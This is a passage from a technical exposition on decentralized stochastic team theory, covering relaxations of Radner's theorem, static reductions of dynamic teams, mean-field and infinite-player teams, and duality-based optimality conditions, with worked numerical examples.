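Radner's theorem requires local finiteness and finitely many team members. From 1982 onwards, researchers relaxed both requirements and worked out how rewriting a dynamic team as a static one affects a person-by-person optimal plan.

### Replacing local finiteness

Local finiteness can fail even when the best plan is obvious. Suppose two members see independent standard normal numbers y1 and y2 and share the cost

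exp(u1 + u2) − (u1 + u2) + (u1 − u2)².

This cost is smooth and strictly convex, and its minimum is at u1 = u2 = 0 whatever the members observe, so always choosing 0 is team-optimal. If both members switch to ui = −yi⁴, the expected cost is finite, because the exponential is at most 1 and the other terms are polynomials. Local finiteness would then require a small enough step in the opposite direction to have a finite expected cost. But ui = h × yi⁴ has an infinite expected cost for every h > 0, because exp(h × yi⁴) grows faster than the normal density shrinks. Radner's theorem therefore does not apply to this team.

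Krainak, Speyer and Marcus published a weaker set of conditions in 1982. As *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* presents them, the cost must still be convex and differentiable in all the actions together, the expected cost must have a lower bound, and the plan in question must have a finite cost. Local finiteness gives way to a condition on first-order effects. Let (g1, ..., gn) be the plan, and let Li be the derivative of the cost with respect to member i's action under that plan. The plan is team-optimal if, for every other plan (h1, ..., hn) with a finite expected cost,

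the expected value of the sum over all members of Li × (hi − gi) is at least 0.

This is hard to check directly because it covers every rival plan. In an easier version, if the plan is stationary, it is enough that each member's term, E[Li × (hi − gi)], is finite on its own for every rival plan with a finite cost. Radner's proof splits the first-order effect into one term per member, and this condition only ensures that the split is valid. In the example, every Li is zero at the best plan, so every term is zero and the theorem applies.

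A third version applies when every permitted plan has a finite cost and each member's strategies form a Hilbert space, such as all rules whose actions have a finite mean square. It also requires the average of Li given yi to belong to that space. Teams with quadratic costs meet this last requirement because Li is a linear function of the actions.

Krainak, Speyer and Marcus applied their conditions to costs that are the exponential of a quadratic. A team with such a cost is risk-averse, because one large loss counts for far more than several moderate ones. One example is the two-member team that earlier illustrated Radner's theorem, with yi = x + vi and the quadratic cost Q = (u1 + u2 − x)² + u1² + u2², if it now minimises the average of exp(Q) instead of the average of Q.

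| Strategy of each member | Average of Q | Average of exp(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | infinite |
| yi/5 | 0.600 | 5.21 |
| 0.279 × yi | 0.662 | 2.89 |

The last row gives the stationary plan for exp(Q), which is team-optimal because the condition on separate terms holds. Since the cost is at least exp(ui²), any other plan with a finite expected cost must make large actions extremely rare, which keeps each term finite. The members act more strongly than in the ordinary team because the exponential gives most weight to the rare cases in which x is large and they fall far short of it.

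Yüksel and Saldi relaxed Radner's convexity condition in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*. Radner required the cost to be convex in the members' actions for almost every state. Members choose their actions without knowing the state, so only averages of the cost matter, and Yüksel and Saldi proved that it is enough for the expected cost given the members' pooled observations to be convex.

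In their example, a random number w is uniform between 0 and 1, and two members choose actions u1 and u2 between 1 and 2. If w is at most 0.9, the cost is (u1 − 2)² + (u2 − 2)². Otherwise it is √(1 + u1) + √(1 + u2), which is concave. Both members know only whether w is below 0.1. Radner's theorem does not apply, because the cost is not convex when w exceeds 0.9. But if the members learn that w is at least 0.1, the convex cost has probability 8/9 and the concave one 1/9. The concavity is slight, so their expected cost is convex, and the person-by-person condition is enough to find the optimal actions, which are both about 1.98.

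They also show that a team can be convex in its strategies only if the cost is convex after averaging given the members' common knowledge. Some teams meet this necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so neither condition settles whether they are convex.

### Two ways to make a dynamic team static

A change of probabilities and Ho and Chu's subtraction of earlier actions, both described above, can each turn a dynamic team into a static one, but only the change of probabilities alters the cost function.

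Subtraction works only if members know the data behind earlier actions and strategies are not random. A change of probabilities requires neither condition, but it does require enough noise in the observations. If member 2 sees member 1's action exactly and the action can be any real number, this method fails because no fixed noise distribution can replace that observation. It always works when the observations come from a finite or countable list.

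Both methods preserve the team optimum, and researchers have used them to prove that optimal strategies exist. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014), for example, proves this for static teams with independent observations, then extends the result to a class of dynamic teams by a change of probabilities.

Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel (2021), in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions Under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*, prove that a change of probabilities preserves person-by-person optimal plans, but that subtraction does not always do so. A change of probabilities preserves them because the strategies are the same functions of the same observations before and after the change, and every set of strategies has the same expected cost. The inequalities that define person-by-person optimality are therefore the same in both versions.

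Subtraction also keeps the cost of every plan the same, but it rewrites the strategies. Suppose member 1 sees y1 and uses u1 = a × y1. Member 2 sees y1 and m = s + u1, where s is noise, and uses u2 = b × m + c × y1. In the static version member 2 sees s in place of m, and the same behaviour becomes

u2 = b × s + (c + a × b) × y1.

If member 1 alone changes a in the dynamic team, b and c stay fixed, so the coefficient c + a × b changes. In the static team, the same change alters both members' strategies. The two versions contain the same plans, but two plans that differ in only one member's strategy in one version can differ in both members' strategies in the other. This does not affect team-optimality, which allows any joint change.

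Sanjari and colleagues' example uses these observations and a cost that becomes, with particular numbers,

½ × u1² + 2 × (u2 − s)² − (u1 − u2 + s)².

We also require u1 to lie between −10 and 10, so that a best plan exists. In the dynamic team, if member 1 always chooses 0 and member 2 copies m, the cost is 0.

- If member 1 alone changes to another u1, member 2's action becomes s + u1. The last term vanishes and the cost is 2.5 × u1², which is worse.
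- If member 2 alone changes, the cost is (u2 − s)², which is no better.

The plan is therefore person-by-person optimal. In the static version, the same behaviour is u1 = 0 and u2 = s. If member 1 changes u1, member 2 does not react, and the cost is −½ × u1². Member 1 can lower the cost to −50 alone, so the plan is not person-by-person optimal. In both versions the lowest cost is −150, with u1 = 10 and u2 = s − 10, or the mirror image.

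A plan can also be person-by-person optimal in the static team but not in the dynamic one. With the cost (u1 − u2 + s)² − ½ × u1², the plan u1 = 0 and u2 = s is person-by-person optimal in the static team. In the dynamic team, member 2 sets u2 = m, so the first term stays zero when member 1 changes u1, and any such change lowers the cost.

### When the two versions agree

Neither of these costs is convex, but a convex cost is not enough to make the versions agree. Suppose the members have nothing random to observe and share the cost (u1 + u2 − 1)² + u1² + u2², and member 2 sees u1 before acting. The best plan is for both to choose 1/3, at a cost of 1/3. Now suppose member 1 chooses 0, and member 2 chooses ½ after seeing 0 and 100 after seeing anything else. The cost is ½, and neither member can lower it alone, because any other choice by member 1 makes member 2 choose 100, and ½ is member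 2's best reply to 0. In the static version, where member 2 chooses ½ whatever member 1 does, member 1 would move to ¼ and lower the cost to 3/8.

Sanjari and colleagues prove that a set of strategies is person-by-person optimal in the dynamic team exactly when its counterpart is in the static team, if three conditions hold:

1. Members can always recover the action-free part of an observation once they know the earlier actions.
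2. The cost is continuously differentiable and convex in all the actions together.
3. Each member's action, with the observations written out, is an affine function of the earlier actions, meaning a linear function plus a term that does not depend on them.

The third condition excludes member 2's jump to 100. Such plans fail when members respond smoothly. If member 2 used ½ + K × u1 for some large K, a small increase in u1 would change u2, but the change in u2 would have no first-order effect on the cost because u2 = ½ is already the best reply to u1 = 0. Member 1 would therefore raise u1 for the direct gain.

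In a partially nested LQG team, the best strategies are linear and satisfy all three conditions. The dynamic version therefore has only one affine person-by-person optimal plan, and it is team-optimal. An engineer solving the person-by-person equations can stop at an affine solution, but a nonlinear solution, if one exists, may have a higher cost.

Members can also avoid the mismatch by sharing their actions along with their observations. Member 2 then subtracts the action it sees instead of the action that member 1's strategy prescribes, so the conversion no longer depends on anyone's strategy, and person-by-person optimal plans correspond one to one. However, sharing actions can create new person-by-person optimal plans, because it gives members more ways to react to departures from a plan, even if those departures never happen.

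The result also depends on who counts as a person. In the standard formulation, a controller that acts at ten moments counts as ten members, each of whom can change only one decision. Sanjari and colleagues compare this with counting the controller as one player who can change all ten decisions at once. Suppose a change of probabilities makes the players' observations independent of one another, while each player's own observations stay linked over time. A plan that no player can improve alone keeps that property after the change, but a plan that cannot be improved by changing a single decision may not. Counting whole controllers also makes person-by-person optimality a stronger condition. If the two choices in the earlier two-by-two table belong to one controller at two moments, (B, B) fails the test because that controller can switch both to A.

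### When a dynamic team is convex

Because a change of probabilities does not change the cost of any plan, a dynamic team is convex in its strategies exactly when its static version is. Yüksel and Saldi use this to confirm that Witsenhausen's counterexample is not convex. They apply the same test to a communication problem in which member 1 sends a signal u1, which adds k² × u1² to the cost, and member 2 estimates y1 from a noisy copy of the signal. This team is not convex either, yet a linear plan is optimal for it. A linear plan can therefore be optimal for a team that fails the test, but convexity cannot be used to prove it.

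They also stated that a partially nested team with a convex cost is convex if subtraction can make it static. Sanjari (2021), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Many Decision Makers and Their Mean-Field Limit*, clarified that this requires members to share their actions as well as their observations. A small example shows the problem. Let y1 and s be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let member 1 use u1 = a × y1, and let member 2, who sees y1 and m = s + u1, use u2 = b × m. If the cost is u1² + u2², its expected value is

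a² + b² + a²b².

The plans (a, b) = (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a cost of 19, but the plan halfway between them, (2, 2), has a cost of 24. Averaging the rules fails here because it multiplies one member's new rule by the other's. If the team averages the actions instead, member 1 does 2 × y1 and member 2 does 2 × s + 3 × y1, and the cost is 17. Member 2 can do this by using 2m − y1. The cost is convex in the members' actions, but this is hard to see from the formulas for their strategies.

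Some teams that are not partially nested behave as if they were. Yüksel and Saldi call an information structure **stochastically partially nested** if, for any cost function, the team has a static version with the same cost function. In their example, two controllers each run their own system, and both can affect and observe a third. A controller could send messages through the third system, but each has a better measurement of its own system than the other has, and the cost does not depend on the third system. Neither has anything useful to tell the other, so the best strategies are linear even though the information structure is nonclassical.

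### Teams with infinitely many members

In a very large team, one member barely affects the average result. Extend the two-member LQG team to N members who each see yi = x + vi, with independent noise, and let the expected cost be

E[(average action − x)²] + ½ × the average of E[ui²].

When N = 2, this is the earlier team with the actions measured in units half as large. For any N, the cost is smooth and strictly convex, so by Radner's theorem exactly one plan is person-by-person optimal, and that plan is the best one.

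If nobody acts, the cost is 1. One member acting alone can lower it by at most 1/(N + 2), by using yi/(1 + 2/N). This reduction is about 0.01 with a hundred members and about a millionth with a million. If the team has infinitely many members and its cost is the limit of these averages, the reduction is zero, so the plan in which nobody acts is person-by-person optimal. So is every other plan with a finite cost, because a change by any finite number of members does not change the limit.

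Researchers on mean-field games, which model very large populations of players who each respond to the average behaviour, avoid this problem by giving each player a separate cost. A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy that is best for each player, given the average that results when everyone uses it. It need not be the best plan for a team. Suppose that member i's part of the cost is (ui − μ)² + (μ − 1)², where μ is the average action. A member who takes μ as given does best to match it, so every common action is an equilibrium, including 0, which gives a cost of 1 per member. The best plan is for everyone to choose 1, which gives a cost of 0. In a finite team, the average cost per member equals the average of (ui − 1)², so each member would choose 1 after taking into account their own small effect on μ.

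Sanjari and Yüksel therefore first look for the best plan for each finite team, then let the number of members grow. In *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* they prove that a plan for the infinite team is team-optimal if its cost is no higher than the limit of the lowest costs of the finite teams, because no plan for the infinite team can have a cost below that limit. In the example, the best strategy is to multiply yi by N/(2N + 1), and the lowest cost is (N + 1)/(2N + 1).

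| Members | Best multiple of yi | Lowest cost | Cost if everyone uses yi/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.6000 | 0.6250 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.5238 | 0.5250 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.5025 | 0.5025 |
| Infinitely many | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |

The limit strategy yi/2 has a cost of 0.5 in the infinite team, which equals the limit of the lowest costs, so it is team-optimal. It is also nearly optimal for a team of ten. This is the practical reason for studying infinite teams, because a designer can calculate one strategy and give it to every member.

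Giving everyone the same strategy needs a justification of its own. Sanjari and Yüksel prove that a team loses nothing by doing so under three conditions. The cost must be convex in the actions, and each member must choose from a convex set. The cost must also be **exchangeable**, which means that it stays the same if the members swap actions. Finally, the observations must be exchangeable too, once the common state (here x) is fixed. The proof is short:

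1. Take any plan and reassign its strategies among the members in a different order. By exchangeability, the expected cost does not change.
2. Average the plans for all possible orders. Every member now has the same strategy.
3. By convexity, the averaged plan costs no more than the average of the plans, which is the cost of the original.

In the two-member team, the cost is 0.75 if only member 1 acts, with u1 = y1/4, or if only member 2 acts, with u2 = y2/4. If the members average the two plans, each uses ui = yi/8 and the cost falls to 0.656.

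With symmetry, the conditions for the limit are mild. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, the actions lie in a bounded, closed and convex set, and the finite teams' best strategies converge for each observation, the limit is team-optimal for the infinite team. The observations may also depend on a common state, as they do on x in the example. When the actions are unbounded, Sanjari and Yüksel instead limit how large the strategies' actions can be on average.

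Without convexity the averaging argument fails, as it did for the two identical sensors that had to use different thresholds. Sanjari shows that a large symmetric team can still use one strategy for everyone if that strategy may be random. Suppose N members must each choose 0 or 1, and the cost is (average − ½)². The cost is zero if half of the members choose each number. If everyone must follow the same non-random rule, the cost is ¼. If each member tosses a fair coin, the expected cost is 1/(4N), which is 0.0025 for a hundred members. In general, an infinite exchangeable team has an optimal plan in which all members use the same strategy and randomise independently, and this plan is nearly optimal for large finite teams. This is consistent with the rule that a team never needs to randomise, because a finite team could assign its members different roles instead.

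One controller who acts forever is also an infinite team, since each time step counts as a member. If the cost is a long-run average, no single action affects it, so every strategy again satisfies the person-by-person condition. This matters for partially nested LQG teams. Ho and Chu proved that linear strategies are optimal when the problem lasts for a fixed number of steps, but in 2021 Sanjari described their optimality under long-run average costs as not settled in general. Sanjari proved that linear strategies are optimal for one class of these problems, teams with symmetric members.

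### Conditions written as prices

Two other approaches express the person-by-person conditions in terms of prices. The first uses the maximum principle, a standard tool for control in continuous time. It gives the state of the system a price equal to the extra future cost from a small increase in the state. The best action at each moment minimises the immediate cost plus the price times the action's effect on the state.

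The two-member LQG team shows how this works when members have different information. Let x be the initial state, let each member subtract ui from it, and let z = x − u1 − u2 be the final state, so that the cost is z² + u1² + u2². The price of the final state is 2z. If a member knew the price, the best action would satisfy 2 × ui = 2z. A member who sees only yi uses the average price, which gives

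ui = E[z | yi].

This is the earlier stationarity condition in another form. The rule ui = yi/5 satisfies it because the average of z given y1 is y1/2 − y1/5 − y1/10 = y1/5.

In continuous time the costate, which measures how a change in the state affects later cost, is a random process. *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems with Decentralized Noiseless Feedback* (2013) uses a change of probabilities to make the state and the information independent of the members' decisions, then derives an equation for the state that runs forward in time and one for the costate that runs backward. Each member's action optimises the average, given that member's information, of the immediate cost plus the action's effect on the state weighted by the costate, while the others' strategies stay at their optimal values. A companion paper, *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential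 Decision Systems with Decentralized Noisy Information* (2013), gives the discrete-time version, in which the transformed states and observations are independent, so the theorems for static teams can apply. The costate equations are person-by-person conditions, and like Radner's they need some form of convexity to guarantee a team optimum.

The other approach, which Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin took in September 2025, treats a team problem as stochastic programming (optimisation under uncertainty) and uses duality, in which the planner drops a constraint and charges a price for violating it instead. For a team, the constraint is that member i's action may depend only on yi. Suppose each member could act on the full state, and the planner paid them a price pi for every unit of action (or charged them, if pi is negative), where pi depends on the state and averages zero given yi. A strategy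 that uses only yi then earns nothing on average, so these prices leave the expected cost of every permitted plan unchanged.

A plan is team-optimal if, for some prices pi that average zero given yi, it minimises the cost less the sum of pi × ui in every state. No permitted plan can do better, because the minimum in each state already allows members to know everything. For a smooth convex cost, the right prices are the derivatives Li, and the zero-average requirement is Radner's stationarity condition. In the two-member team, L1 = 2 × (2y1 + y2)/5 − 2x. When x, y1 and y2 are all 1, this is −0.8, so if member 1 knew the state, raising u1 would reduce the cost at a rate of 0.8 per unit.

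Duality also explains why a person-by-person optimum may not be a team optimum when the cost has kinks. In the earlier example with the cost 2|u1 − u2| + |u1 + u2 − 2|, the members observe nothing, so every price must be zero. At (0, 0) the first term has a kink, and its slope can be anything from −2 to 2. If t is a number between −1 and 1, the possible slopes of the whole cost are 2t − 1 for member 1 and −2t − 1 for member 2. Member 1's slope is zero when t = ½, and member 2's is zero when t = −½. Neither member can therefore lower the cost by moving alone, but the two conditions need different values of t. A team optimum needs one value of t that makes both slopes zero, as t = 0 does at (1, 1), where the second term also has a kink and its slope can be 0.
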